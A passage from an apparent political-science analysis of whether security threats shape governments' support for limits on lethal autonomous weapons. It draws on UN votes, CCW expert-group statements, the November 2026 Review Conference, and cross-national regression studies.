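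That figure slightly overstates the strength of the evidence. The calculation treats the members as making 32 separate decisions, but the three Baltic states and Poland often coordinate their foreign policy, so five abstentions may amount to two or three independent choices. A land border is also an easy measure to choose after seeing who abstained. If only states that border Russia or Belarus count as exposed, four of the six exposed states abstained, compared with two of the other 26, so the pattern does not depend on the exact definition. Both definitions class Türkiye as unexposed, but it borders Syria, Iraq and Iran and could reasonably be classed as exposed. All six abstainers would then be exposed states under the broader definition.

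Some states exposed to a threat from Russia still voted yes, including Norway and Finland, which has the longest border with Russia of any NATO member. Hungary and Slovakia, which border Ukraine, also voted yes, though their governments have been friendlier to Moscow than most in the alliance and may not have felt the same danger. Outside NATO, Ukraine abstained, but Georgia and Moldova voted yes in 2023 and 2024, even though Russia fought a war with Georgia in 2008 and has troops in a breakaway region of Moldova. Moldova later co-sponsored the 2025 resolution.

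### The same states a year earlier and a year later

Borders stay the same from year to year, so a single vote cannot show whether the threat changed a state's position. Comparing it with earlier and later votes is more useful. The table counts the members that abstained or voted against. Sweden, which joined NATO in March 2024, is included in the 23 throughout.

| Plenary | The nine border members | The other 23 |
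|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | 1 (Türkiye abstained) |
| 2024 | 5 (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained) | 1 (Türkiye abstained) |
| 2025 | 1 (Poland abstained) | 2 (Türkiye abstained, the United States voted against) |

In December 2023 all nine border members voted yes, and so did Ukraine. Russia's full-scale invasion had begun 22 months earlier, leaving governments plenty of time to turn against limits in response.

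By December 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine were no longer listed as abstaining. The UN named only the states that abstained or voted against, and 16 members did not vote, so a state's absence from the list does not prove that it voted yes. But all five had voted on both earlier occasions, and it would be odd for them all to miss the same meeting. They probably returned to voting yes while the war continued.

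None of these governments abstained in 2023, five did in 2024, and only Poland did in 2025. The threat from Russia did not rise and fall in that way, but the New York consultations appeared in 2024 and disappeared in 2025. If the five governments had concluded in 2024 that autonomous weapons were too useful for them to accept limits, they would probably have kept abstaining in 2025, especially since that year's text mentioned future negotiations.

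The wording therefore explains the timing better than the threat does, but it is not the only possible explanation. In 2024 the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's calls to "urgently conclude" a binding instrument, and in 2025 it noted his softer calls to "commence" negotiations. In 2025 it also quoted his remark that work in the CCW was "moving in the right direction". Between the two votes, the United States switched from yes to no, and no other NATO member voted against. Any of these could have influenced some of the five.

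Threat may still explain which governments objected. All 32 NATO allies faced the same paragraph about talks in New York, and those that declined to vote for it were mostly the ones nearest the war. A government that expects to need a weapon has reason to keep the talks in the CCW, where it holds a veto, even if its public arguments are about technical expertise.

But a state can prefer the CCW and still support limits. Pakistan, which wants a new protocol with prohibitions, also told the First Committee in 2023 that the expert group should do the work. Japan and South Korea, which oppose a binding instrument, said the same. All three voted yes in 2023 and 2024.

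The votes are thus weak evidence that threat makes governments oppose limits. They fit better with a narrower claim, that governments near a war are quicker to object when talks about limits leave a forum they can control. Even that claim rests mainly on one vote by six governments. Explaining why those six in particular voted as they did would require evidence about their security policies, which roll calls don't provide.

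### Other weapons on the same morning

In the meeting that approved the 2023 text, the First Committee also voted on two resolutions calling on states to join the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which were already in force. The landmine text passed by 161 to 1 with 16 abstentions, and the cluster munitions text by 139 to 1 with 35 abstentions.

Governments openly cited security threats when explaining these votes. South Korea abstained on both because of what its delegate called the unique security situation on the Korean Peninsula. Pakistan said that landmines were integral to the defence of long borders with no natural obstacles. Egypt cited long borders and extraordinary security challenges, and Cuba cited six decades of American hostility. All four then voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons. Egypt went further and argued for a two-tier set of rules, saying that an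 algorithm must not have full control over decisions to kill.

These governments were presumably no safer when they voted on autonomous weapons. They seem to have voted differently because the landmine text urged them to give up a weapon they had in the ground, while the autonomous weapons text asked them to submit their views. If states ever vote on a finished treaty on autonomous weapons, the landmine vote is probably the better guide to how threatened governments will behave. The comparison is imperfect, though, because armies have relied on landmines for generations and few have come to rely on autonomous weapons to the same degree.

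### What the votes cannot show

In each plenary vote, between 90 and 93% of participating states voted yes. The number that voted no or abstained was 15 in 2023, 18 in 2024 and 13 in 2025. Separating the effects of threat, alliances, arms exports and friendship with Russia depends on these few governments, many of which score high on several of these factors at once. Iran, for example, is threatened, makes drones and has close ties to Moscow, and any of the three could explain its abstention.

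The size of the majority also depends on the drafting, because Austria and its co-sponsors adjusted the text to win large majorities. If they had pressed for a mandate to negotiate in 2024, more states would surely have abstained or voted no, and the roll call would have been better evidence of which states accept limits. The sponsors' caution in 2025 may have led several governments to return to voting yes without changing their views.

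A state may also support a text it cares little about in return for help with one that matters to it, or vote with a patron to stay on good terms. There are many opportunities to do so. In 2025 the First Committee adopted 63 drafts, 49 of them by recorded vote. Nobody publishes such bargains, so their effect on any one total is guesswork, but some changes of vote are hard to explain by anything to do with weapons. Mali and Niger joined Russia in voting against the 2023 text in committee, but both voted yes in the plenary a year later, while still facing insurgencies at home. Argentina told the committee in 2023 that it had helped to submit a draft protocol with prohibitions on autonomous weapons, but in 2025 it abstained. On the same day it was the only state to join Israel and the United States in voting against a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. Argentina's government and foreign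 policy had changed in those two years, though its borders had not become more dangerous.

Absences distort the totals less. The first resolution won 164 votes in committee but 152 in the plenary seven weeks later, mainly because fewer delegations voted. In 2024 the total rose from 161 in committee to 166 in the plenary after Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added yes votes, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some absences are involuntary, since a member that falls two years behind on its UN dues can lose its vote. A delegation that missed a vote or pressed the wrong button can later tell the UN Secretariat how it meant to vote. The Secretariat prints these "voting intentions" beside the results, as in the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the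 report of the First Committee* (2025), but does not change the official totals.

For a study of threat, which states did not vote matters more than how many. Azerbaijan, which fought Armenia in 2020 and 2023, did not vote in the plenary in 2023 or 2024. Armenia voted yes both times and co-sponsored the 2025 text. A data set that drops absent states would include Armenia but leave out its rival.

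The largest problem is that a yes vote is weak evidence of support for a binding instrument. In January 2024, shortly after 152 states had voted yes, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) counted more than 100 that wanted a new treaty. The gap was no smaller in 2026. In October, 163 states voted yes in committee. A month later, nearly 100 countries backed negotiations on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted a little over 70 that accepted the expert group's text as a basis for negotiations. Some of the difference arises because many Assembly members do not belong to the CCW. The rest comes from governments that vote to discuss a subject without wanting a treaty on it.

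Seven of the twelve governments that opposed a binding instrument in Automated Decision Research's April 2025 tally had voted yes in the 2023 plenary: Australia, Estonia, Japan, Poland, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. One or two of them may have hardened their positions between the vote and the tally, but the United States was already opposed in 2023. It voted yes again in 2024, on a text that lacked a mandate for treaty negotiations largely because the United States had objected to one.

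## What governments say in the expert group

Unlike roll-call votes, speeches contain reasons, or at least the ones that governments are willing to give in public. This makes them the natural place to look for a link between a country's fears and its position on autonomous weapons. They are harder to compare than votes because delegates don't have to answer a particular question, or speak at all.

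### Turning speeches into data

To compare a large number of statements, researchers write a codebook, which is a list of questions with a fixed set of answers, and have readers apply it to every text. On this subject, the three most important questions are what outcome the speaker wants, if any (a binding instrument, something weaker, or no new rules), what reason the speaker gives, and whether the speaker mentions a threat. The threat may be a particular one, such as a named enemy or a dangerous border, or just a worsening security environment. Ideally, two people code each text separately. If they often disagree, the categories are too vague.

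Even ordinary diplomatic sentences are hard to code. In September 2026 Mexico's delegate asked for "a clear negotiation mandate to draft an international instrument" with prohibitions. Mexico almost certainly meant a treaty, since it co-sponsored a proposal for one a month later, but the delegate did not use the word "binding". A strict coder would record the legal form as unstated, while a coder who knows Mexico's record would enter it as binding, and that code would then reflect more than the speech itself.

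Software can do part of the work by counting words and placing speeches on a scale according to their vocabulary. This saves labour and treats every speech alike, but it works best where opponents use different words, and delegates in Geneva mostly use the same ones. A program that counts mentions of human control, for example, would place Russia and Austria close together. Russia's delegate called human control "an important element" in complying with the laws of war, but said that each state should decide what form it takes. Austria's delegate said that humans must always remain in control.

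States also choose when to speak. A small mission may have one diplomat covering every disarmament meeting, so its silence can mean indifference, agreement or a scheduling conflict. A government that fears its neighbour but also wants a good humanitarian reputation has a particular reason to stay silent. If such governments are common, a data set of speeches will make states look more sharply divided than they are, and coding the silent ones as neutral would be a guess.

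### The replies of 2024

The General Assembly's first resolution reduced this problem by having the UN ask every government the same question. The UN invited replies in February 2024 and had received 91 by August. Automated Decision Research coded the 58 from states, groups of states and intergovernmental organisations.

| Position in the reply | Replies (of 58) |
|---|---|
| Supports some prohibitions or regulations | 47 |
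| Supports a standard of human control | 36 |
| Clearly supports negotiating a binding instrument | 35 |
| Regards the CCW as the right or preferable forum | 27 |
| Mentions the need to ban systems that target people | 12 |

Only 49 of the 58 replies came from individual states, about a quarter of the UN's members, though 152 states had voted to request them. The other nine came from bodies such as the European Union and CARICOM, the Caribbean Community. The overview at one point wrongly attributes all 58 to individual states.

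The main result depends on how many of the nine group replies backed a treaty. If all nine did, then 26 of the 49 states backed one, or 53%. At least two of the nine called for a legal instrument (CARICOM's reply and the summary of a conference that Austria had hosted), so at most 33 states did, or 67%. The same organisation's tally of all governments in April 2025 had 66% in favour. States that replied were therefore probably no keener on a treaty than the rest, and perhaps a little less keen.

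In twelve replies, governments favoured some kind of rule without clearly favouring a treaty. Bosnia and Herzegovina wanted international standards but had no declared position on a binding instrument. Canada wrote that it was unclear what gaps in the law a new treaty would fill.

Bulgaria, Chile and Pakistan wanted the talks to stay in the CCW and wanted a new protocol. Australia also wanted the talks to stay there but opposed any binding instrument for the time being.

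The published totals include no count of security reasons or threats, although some appear in the summaries of individual replies. Argentina, for example, supported a binding instrument but asked for a balance between "defensive needs and humanitarian protection". It abstained in 2025, which shows that these codes can go out of date.

### Twenty-three statements in September 2026

In the week after the expert group adopted its final report, the CCW's parties met to prepare the Review Conference. The first 23 delegations to comment on the report all had the same question in front of them, which was what should happen next, and none of them had to vote. The UN published a machine transcript, and some speakers used interpreters, so the exact wording is approximate. Applying the codebook's first question gives this result:

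| What the delegation asked for | Delegations |
|---|---|
| Negotiations | Austria, Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama, Philippines, South Africa, Switzerland |
| Negotiations, but ready to accept something else | France |
| More discussion, or a new mandate of no stated kind | China, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Peru, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, United Kingdom, United States |

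Six of the ten delegations in the top row specified a protocol or a legally binding text. The other four (Colombia, Mexico, the Philippines and South Africa) asked for negotiations without saying how binding the result should be.

None of the 23 delegations named an enemy, a border or an attack that it feared. Only four spoke of security, all in general terms. India said that states "inhabit different security realities" and that any instrument should take everyone's concerns into account. Japan wanted a balance between humanitarian and security considerations. Austria called regulation urgent because of the weapons' effect on peace and security, and South Africa pointed to rising military spending and geopolitical tension. Switzerland called the issue "geopolitically challenging", which might count as a fifth under a looser coding rule.

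States that mention security take different positions on when to negotiate. South Africa cited a more dangerous world as a reason to negotiate now, while India mentioned security in a statement that asked for more time to deliberate. A data set that recorded only whether a speaker mentioned security would miss this important difference.

South Korea and Cuba are the most useful comparison. Both had cited hostile neighbours when the First Committee discussed landmines in 2023. In Geneva, South Korea's delegate talked about keeping all the major states in one process, and Cuba's talked about accountability and the wishes of the majority. These speeches do not show which of the two has an enemy army on its border, though South Korea may have raised its security in a general statement the day before.

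### The security arguments

Delegations make arguments that bear on security, but most of these are about weapons or law in general, and a safe country could make them as easily as a threatened one.

The usual argument against new rules is that existing law suffices. Russia said so most bluntly in September. Australia argued more narrowly in its 2024 reply that the laws of war contain no express requirement of human control over a weapon. The American delegate asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply, without saying that the law was complete. Austria answered that without agreed rules there would be a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

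Brazil's complaint about the final report is harder for the sceptics to answer. The report left out the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, which Brazil considers already part of the law. If governments agreed on what existing law requires, they would lose nothing by writing it down, so the omission suggests that at least one of them saw a disadvantage in doing so. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute.

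Russia also argues that autonomy makes war less harmful. Its delegate saw "big advantages" in autonomous weapons and said they could "significantly reduce the negative impact" of their use under humanitarian law. This argument concerns the protection of civilians. The claim that machines can replace soldiers who would otherwise die appears in none of the 23 statements, although a country short of soldiers would have most reason to make it.

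Another objection is that limits would restrain only the states that accept them, and Singapore came closest to making it. Its delegate said that a treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with the most capable weapons had not joined, and that a premature treaty would not be the gold standard the world needs. In the earlier calculation, this amounts to claiming that p, the chance that the rival complies, is low. But Singapore was talking about which states would join, and no delegation accused another of planning to join and cheat.

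The exposed states also did not press for inspections, although Jervis's reasoning suggests they would. The closest proposal came from the United States and India, which suggested that governments share information about how they apply the rules at home. The American version was explicitly voluntary.

In its 2024 reply, China wrote that every country should approach autonomous weapons with the aim of preventing a new arms race, but also that sweeping restrictions could undermine states' legitimate defence. It proposed sorting the weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would ban as they had banned blinding lasers, and "acceptable" ones, which a separate legal instrument would cover. How much this would restrain China depends on where states draw the line. If they banned only weapons that armies can easily do without, as they did with blinding lasers, the list of unacceptable weapons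 could be very short.

Austria's security argument concerns risks that all states would share. The summary of its 2024 conference, which 32 states had endorsed by that August, warned that autonomous weapons could lower the political threshold for using force and that machines reacting to one another could accidentally escalate a conflict. Austria itself is neutral, most of its neighbours are NATO members, and it is about as safe as any European state.

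The Caribbean states spoke for countries that will never build autonomous weapons. CARICOM's concerns included criminals and terrorist groups acquiring them, and the consequences for policing and border security. These concerns reflect a real fear of armed attack, but a study that measures threat by rivalries between states would score most of these countries at zero.

The Philippines argued that the great military powers should not dominate the discussion, and it backed a negotiating mandate. It has a long-running maritime dispute with China and an alliance with the United States. Under Risse's theory, a smaller state whose rival is a major power should be wary of limits. If states follow their allies, the Philippines should also have been as unenthusiastic about limits as the United States. Its position fits neither expectation, though it is only one country.

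### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria's delegate warned in September that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". In October supporters of a treaty put forward two timetables. Under one, proposed by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, the expert group would negotiate a protocol in 25 days of meetings during 2027 (Magnus Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Løvold writes a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and his reports are the most detailed public account of the negotiations.

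On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, circulated a slower plan, with fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol at the end. He circulated it as designated chair of the committee that would handle the subject, so it was an attempt at compromise rather than Peru's national position. In its own statement in September, Peru had been more cautious and had acknowledged that governments disagreed about what kind of instrument they wanted.

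Six days later the First Committee voted on that year's resolution, which called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no. The text was stronger than the 2025 one, although the instrument it called for need not be a treaty.

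The opponents wanted something else altogether. The table sets their aims beside the two October plans and the eventual result.

| Plan | Time | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states | 25 days in 2027 | Protocol |
| Schialer's draft | 30 days over 2027 and 2028 | Protocol |
| United States | Five years | Voluntary, non-binding norms |
| Russia | Open-ended | Continued discussion |
| Adopted on 21 November | 2027 and 2028 | "An instrument", legal form undecided |

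The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda. On the eve of the meeting, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) had reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations, such as the European Union, speak. Such a dispute uses up time, which matters a great deal in a five-day conference to the side that wants a decision.

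By the middle of the week a clear majority supported Schialer's plan, and about a dozen states backed the one-year timetable. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The positions of the larger European states were less clear. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the countries that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. But it also lists European and NATO states in general, as well as Ukraine, China and Iran, among those willing to have a protocol. France had told the September meeting that the next mandate could be a negotiating mandate, so the larger European states may have been prepared to negotiate while hoping for a non-binding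 text.

Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the wording then quickly weakened. By Thursday evening the key phrases were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate" and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon the term "framework protocol" appeared, and nobody seemed to know what it meant. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that evening that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal.

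Overnight, the supporters of a treaty gave up one element after another. They offered an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that everyone would presume to be a protocol, then dropped that presumption. At about two in the morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The instrument no longer had to be a treaty, but Russia still refused, reportedly objecting to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The talks ended shortly before five.

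Under the mandate the conference adopted, the expert group will develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to the legal news service Jurist. The group must work by consensus, so any state that could block a treaty in November 2026 can also block one in 2028.

The Swiss president of the conference called the agreement a significant step forward. According to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu also called it a significant achievement but acknowledged that the glass could be half full or half empty. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. On the wording alone, the critics have the better case. The previous mandate had told the group to "formulate"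 elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature, and "elaborate an instrument" goes only slightly further.

Accounts differ on how much of the blame belongs to the United States. Løvold treats Washington and Moscow as partners in weakening the text. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering in bad faith and said the American delegates had been looking for wording everyone could accept. Both accounts could be true, because once Russia had made clear that it would refuse, the United States could be helpful without risking a treaty.

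### Stated reasons and real ones

Iran, which has been at war with the United States, and Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, were both reportedly willing to have a protocol. This fits Glaser's idea that a threatened state may want to restrain a stronger enemy. But the delegations could see that Russia was likely to block a treaty, so supporting one carried little risk of having to comply with it. Israel, which also has many enemies, had voted against the resolution three weeks earlier.

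Threatened governments have reasons to avoid talking about threats in the expert group. A delegate who says that the army needs drones that can attack without an operator reveals something about the army's plans and shortages to the enemy. The CCW is also a humanitarian treaty, so a legal objection sounds better there than a military one. A government that expects to lose on substance can argue about procedure instead. According to Løvold, Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. That may have been accurate, but Moscow could have sent him instructions if it had wanted to agree.

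States occasionally reveal their interests. During the conference Russia cited one of its working papers from 2024, which called for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. Türkiye was more specific on the last day of the expert group's work in September. According to the UN transcript, its delegate asked the group to record that nothing in the report should affect research, development and industrial activity or require anyone to share source code or training data. Türkiye also asked for it to be understood that human control did not mean constant, direct control at every stage of a weapon's use. Türkiye exports armed drones, so it has obvious reasons to make both points, and its statement did not mention an enemy.

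Some supporters of a treaty, like its opponents, don't mention threats. Panama and New Zealand spoke only of law, victims and urgency, but neither has a large autonomous weapons programme to give up, and a treaty would constrain them far less than other countries. Their humanitarian reasons may be entirely sincere, but they would probably have given the same speeches if they weren't.

Türkiye and China had both given the lack of an agreed definition as a reason to wait. Once the expert group had its working characterization, Türkiye still opposed a binding instrument, so the missing definition had not been the obstacle. China reportedly became willing to accept a protocol, which suggests that its condition was more than an excuse, though it had not yet had to say which weapons it would call unacceptable.

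## Statistical studies across countries

Regression is the usual way to separate influences that occur together. It estimates how much an outcome varies between countries that differ in one respect, such as having a hostile neighbour, but are alike in the others the model includes. The largest such study of threat and arms control is by Risse, who analysed General Assembly votes on all kinds of weapons from 1994 to 2016. His data contain no votes on autonomous weapons because the Assembly first voted on them in 2023. Rosendorf (2021), in *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots*, studied autonomous weapons directly, but when only about 30 governments wanted a ban.

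### How Risse scored the votes

Voting yes on an arms control resolution does not always mean supporting limits. For example, several Assembly resolutions have asked exporters to relax their controls, and a government that wants tight controls should vote against them. Risse and a student assistant therefore read all 1,178 arms control resolutions adopted by the Assembly in those years and sorted them by hand.

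About three-quarters of the resolutions clearly strengthen arms control, and on these a yes scores 1, an abstention 0.5 and a no 0. Another tenth lean towards limits but contain a passage that a supporter of arms control might dislike, so a yes or an abstention scores 1 and a no scores 0.5. Fewer than one in twenty weaken arms control, and on these a yes scores 0. He dropped the remaining tenth because they were mainly about something else. He kept resolutions that passed without a vote and counted every state as supporting them.

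The average score is 0.939, and most governments rank about where one would expect. Ireland, Sweden and Austria are near the top, and the United States is last at 0.808. The scores also reflect changes in policy. The American average was 0.742 under George W. Bush and 0.843 under Bill Clinton and Barack Obama.

Japan ranks first, at 0.980, yet it is one of the twelve governments that opposed a binding instrument on autonomous weapons in the April 2025 tally. In Japan's case, at least, general support for arms control is a poor predictor of the government's position on these weapons. More than a third of the resolutions deal with nuclear weapons and only about a sixth with conventional ones, which also limits how far the results apply to autonomous weapons.

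### Rivalry in general

The main model uses 135,868 observations from 169 countries, each one country's vote on one resolution. For every country and year, Risse recorded whether the state was in an interstate rivalry. The model then compared scores while controlling for democracy, income, trade, military capability, civil conflict, nuclear weapons, EU and NATO membership, region, the subject of the resolution, and other factors.

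A coefficient in this model is a difference in average score. Moving from yes to abstention, or from abstention to no, lowers the score on an ordinary resolution by half a point. A coefficient of −0.005 therefore means one such step down in every 100 resolutions. Almost all votes are favourable, so even this small difference would, by his calculation, move a country down five or six places in the ranking.

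Rivalry had a coefficient of −0.0009, or about one step down per 550 resolutions. The p-value was about 0.56, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time if rivalry made no difference. Replacing rivalries with actual militarized disputes gave a coefficient of 0.0004, which is no clearer.

A null result does not by itself show that an effect is absent, because noisy data can miss a real one. Risse therefore set −0.005 as the smallest effect he would call meaningful and checked whether the data were compatible with it. They were not, since the 90% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from −0.004 to 0.002. In the journal version, *External threats and state support for arms control* (2024), Risse reported no significant effect across a variety of models. This is good evidence against the simple view that threatened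 governments oppose arms control across the board.

The result is less precise for contested votes. The average score is 0.939 over all resolutions but 0.867 over those that went to a recorded vote. Since every state scores 1 when there is no vote, these averages imply that a little over half of the observations come from resolutions on which states could not differ. Any effect of rivalry would have to come from the rest, where it would be about twice as large. The lower end of the interval would then be roughly −0.009 per recorded vote, or one step down in nearly 60 recorded votes. The data do not exclude an effect of that size, though it would still be modest.

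Another problem is that the control variables may hide part of the effect of threat. Some countries joined NATO or built nuclear weapons because they felt threatened. A model that holds NATO membership and nuclear weapons constant leaves out any influence that threat has through them, and both have sizeable negative coefficients. Risse acknowledges this problem, but he got the same null result when he removed various controls, so they probably do not hide a large effect.

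The study also mostly compares countries with each other. Rivalries tend to last for decades, so a model that compared each country only with itself over time would have discarded much of the variation. He ran such a model as a check and again found no effect, but it had few changes in rivalry to draw on. The study is therefore better evidence on whether threatened states differ from safe ones than on whether a government changes its position when the threat it faces grows.

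The 2024 article leaves open whether threats have no effect or have opposing effects that cancel out. The published regressions estimate only average scores, which cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but the spread of scores might. If the effects cancel out as in the worked example earlier, threatened states should have the same average as safe ones but more widely scattered scores.

### Rivals that are major powers

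Risse also tested the cancelling-out idea by separating rivals that are major powers from other rivals, in a model of 159,423 votes. Among states that are not major powers, a rivalry with a major power lowered the score by 0.010, or two steps down in every 100 resolutions (p < 0.001). Among the seven major powers, the coefficient was about as large but positive, and chance could easily explain it (p about 0.73). The negative effect among non-major powers was significant in every robustness check, but the difference between the two groups was not quite significant in all of them. Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control* summarises a later article by Risse with the same finding.

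He takes this as support for his argument that major powers can bend treaties in their own favour. A simpler explanation is that major powers are more dangerous enemies. He answers that if danger were the reason, nuclear-armed rivals should have at least as strong an effect, but in his models their effect was weaker. This does not settle the question. Five of the seven major powers have nuclear weapons, so the two lists mostly contain the same rivals. A smaller nuclear-armed state may also worry its neighbours less than a state with a large conventional army does.

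The coefficient also pools countries in very different positions. His main examples of states that oppose treaties because of a powerful rival are Iran and North Korea, whose rival is the United States. A government that fears Russia may share Washington's view of a treaty, or want Washington's protection more than the treaty. If the two kinds of states behave differently, −0.010 is an average that may describe neither.

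He also tested the reverse case, major powers with weaker rivals, and found that they scored about 0.033 higher than major powers without such rivals. This fits the idea that strong states like to restrain weak ones, but he warns against reading too much into a result from seven countries. The result also applies poorly to autonomous weapons, since four of the seven (Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) oppose a binding instrument.

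### Allies, nuclear weapons and arms firms

The table converts the same models' estimates for the rival explanations into steps down or up per 100 resolutions. A step down is a move from yes to abstention or from abstention to no.

| Factor | Coefficient | Steps per 100 resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry with any state | −0.001 | No detectable effect |
| Rivalry with a major power, among other states | −0.010 | 2 down |
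| Rivalry with a major power, among major powers | 0.010 | No detectable effect |
| NATO membership | −0.012 to −0.014 | 2 to 3 down |
| Having nuclear weapons | −0.057 to −0.069 | 11 to 14 down |
| Hosting a large arms firm | 0.004 | No detectable effect |
| Civil war, conventional weapons only | 0.008 | 1 to 2 up |

Having nuclear weapons matters by far the most, and NATO membership matters slightly more than having a major power as a rival. The NATO figure probably reflects the many resolutions on nuclear disarmament, which conflict with the alliance's reliance on nuclear deterrence, so it is weak evidence that alliances matter more than threats. Risse's civil-war models offer some support for this explanation. They include EU membership but not NATO membership, and most EU members are also in NATO. EU members scored about the same as other states on conventional weapons (−0.001) but 0.021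 lower on everything else.

Autonomous weapons fall into the conventional category, and for conventional weapons this evidence gives little reason to expect US allies to be less supportive of limits than other states. If allies are less supportive of limits on autonomous weapons, the reason would have to be something else, such as plans to fight alongside American forces.

The estimated coefficient for arms producers is close to zero and slightly positive. It appears to be −0.071 in one column of the dissertation's results, but the entries in that column have probably shifted down a row, because −0.071 nearly matches the coefficient for nuclear-armed states in the other columns.

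The measure of arms production is crude. It counts any country that ever hosted one of the world's hundred largest arms companies, as listed by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. This puts a country with one large shipbuilder in the same group as the United States, and does not separate makers of tanks from makers of drones. Results based on this measure are therefore weak evidence that industry does not matter to positions on autonomous weapons.

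### Civil wars

Civil war, by contrast, was associated with slightly more support. On the 193 resolutions about conventional weapons, Risse found that states in a civil war scored 0.008 higher than others, or about three more favourable votes over the whole set. He found no difference on resolutions about other weapons. He left out the United States because his source counts its campaign against al-Qaeda as a civil war, and the Bush years would have distorted the result. In the Middle East, governments at war with rebels were less supportive than others.

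To find out why, he read 446 speeches on conventional arms control by 27 governments with civil wars at home. In 122 of them, the speaker connected the country's position with the war. The speaker mentioned a benefit of limits, such as keeping weapons from rebels or reducing the harm to civilians, in 116 of these and a disadvantage for the government's own forces in 29. India, Algeria and Pakistan gave about a third of the speeches, while eight governments with civil wars gave none.

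The published article reports the same finding as the dissertation but explains it differently. According to the dissertation, governments accept the tighter limits on themselves because fewer weapons make a civil war less destructive. In the article, *Civil war and state support for conventional arms control*, Risse (2025) argued instead that states design these limits mainly to curb the rebels.

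The difference matters for the Geneva rules, which would restrain armies far more than rebels. A government fighting rebels might still welcome the rules if the dissertation is right, but would have little reason to if the article is right. The positive coefficient is consistent with both accounts.

### Who called for a ban on autonomous weapons

Rosendorf asked why some governments wanted to prohibit a weapon before anyone had fielded it in large numbers. He argues that a state prefers an early ban when it lacks the means or the incentive to develop the weapon itself. He tested this on a data set of national positions at a single point in time and found that countries with greater financial and technological capacities were less likely to support a ban. States with a strong humanitarian orientation were more likely to support one, as were those with long experience in particular arms control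 regimes.

Risse's civil-war models support the finding on capacity. On conventional weapons, a state's score fell by 0.005 for each unit on a logarithmic scale of national capabilities, so a state with a hundred times the capabilities of another would score about 0.023 lower, or nearly five steps in 100 resolutions. That is more than twice the estimated effect of a rivalry with a major power, although the two figures come from different models and sets of resolutions.

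The two studies differ on democracy. Rosendorf found that democracies and autocracies were both less likely to support a ban than regimes in between. In Risse's models the score rises steadily with democracy, but those models fit a straight line and so cannot show a peak in the middle. According to Peace Research Center Prague, Risse also found that democracies back limits on conventional weapons whoever proposes them, but back nuclear limits only when other democracies take the lead.

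The capacity argument is useful for studying threat because it separates a state's incentive to acquire autonomous weapons from its means of doing so. A government that feels threatened has the incentive. If it cannot build or buy the weapons, it loses nothing under a ban, which also restrains its enemy. If it can, a ban takes away something it may need. Threat should then lower support for limits only among states that have the means, and an average over all threatened states would show little effect. Cheap drones have put the means within reach of many more governments since the study, so some of the poorer states that supported a ban may now have more to lose.

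In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil studies agreements since 1850 and cases such as weather weapons, and reaches a different conclusion about early limits in general. He argues that early control attracts only unusually far-sighted states that suspect their lead in a technology will not last. Current positions on autonomous weapons fit Rosendorf's conclusion better, because the United States and Israel oppose a binding instrument. But these two states may expect to stay ahead. A regression on capacity cannot detect this, because nobody has measured what governments expect.

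In the article's conclusion, quoted in posts collected by Altmetric, Rosendorf wrote that it would be "exceedingly difficult" to win over the most relevant countries if campaigners insisted on prohibition. He named Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States, three of which voted against the October 2026 resolution.

An earlier forecast was less accurate. The Charles University master's thesis *Campaign to stop 'killer robots'* (2018) coded states' statements in UN forums and used the median voter theorem to predict the result. According to the theorem, when voters decide by majority and their preferences lie on a single scale, the middle voter's preferred option wins. The thesis predicted a moderately binding mix of prohibition and regulation, such as a framework convention or a moratorium. Eight years later the CCW had agreed only to develop an instrument of undecided legal form.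 The thesis may have identified the middle position correctly, but the CCW decides by consensus, so the most reluctant state can block an agreement. A better forecast for the CCW would therefore start from Russia's position.

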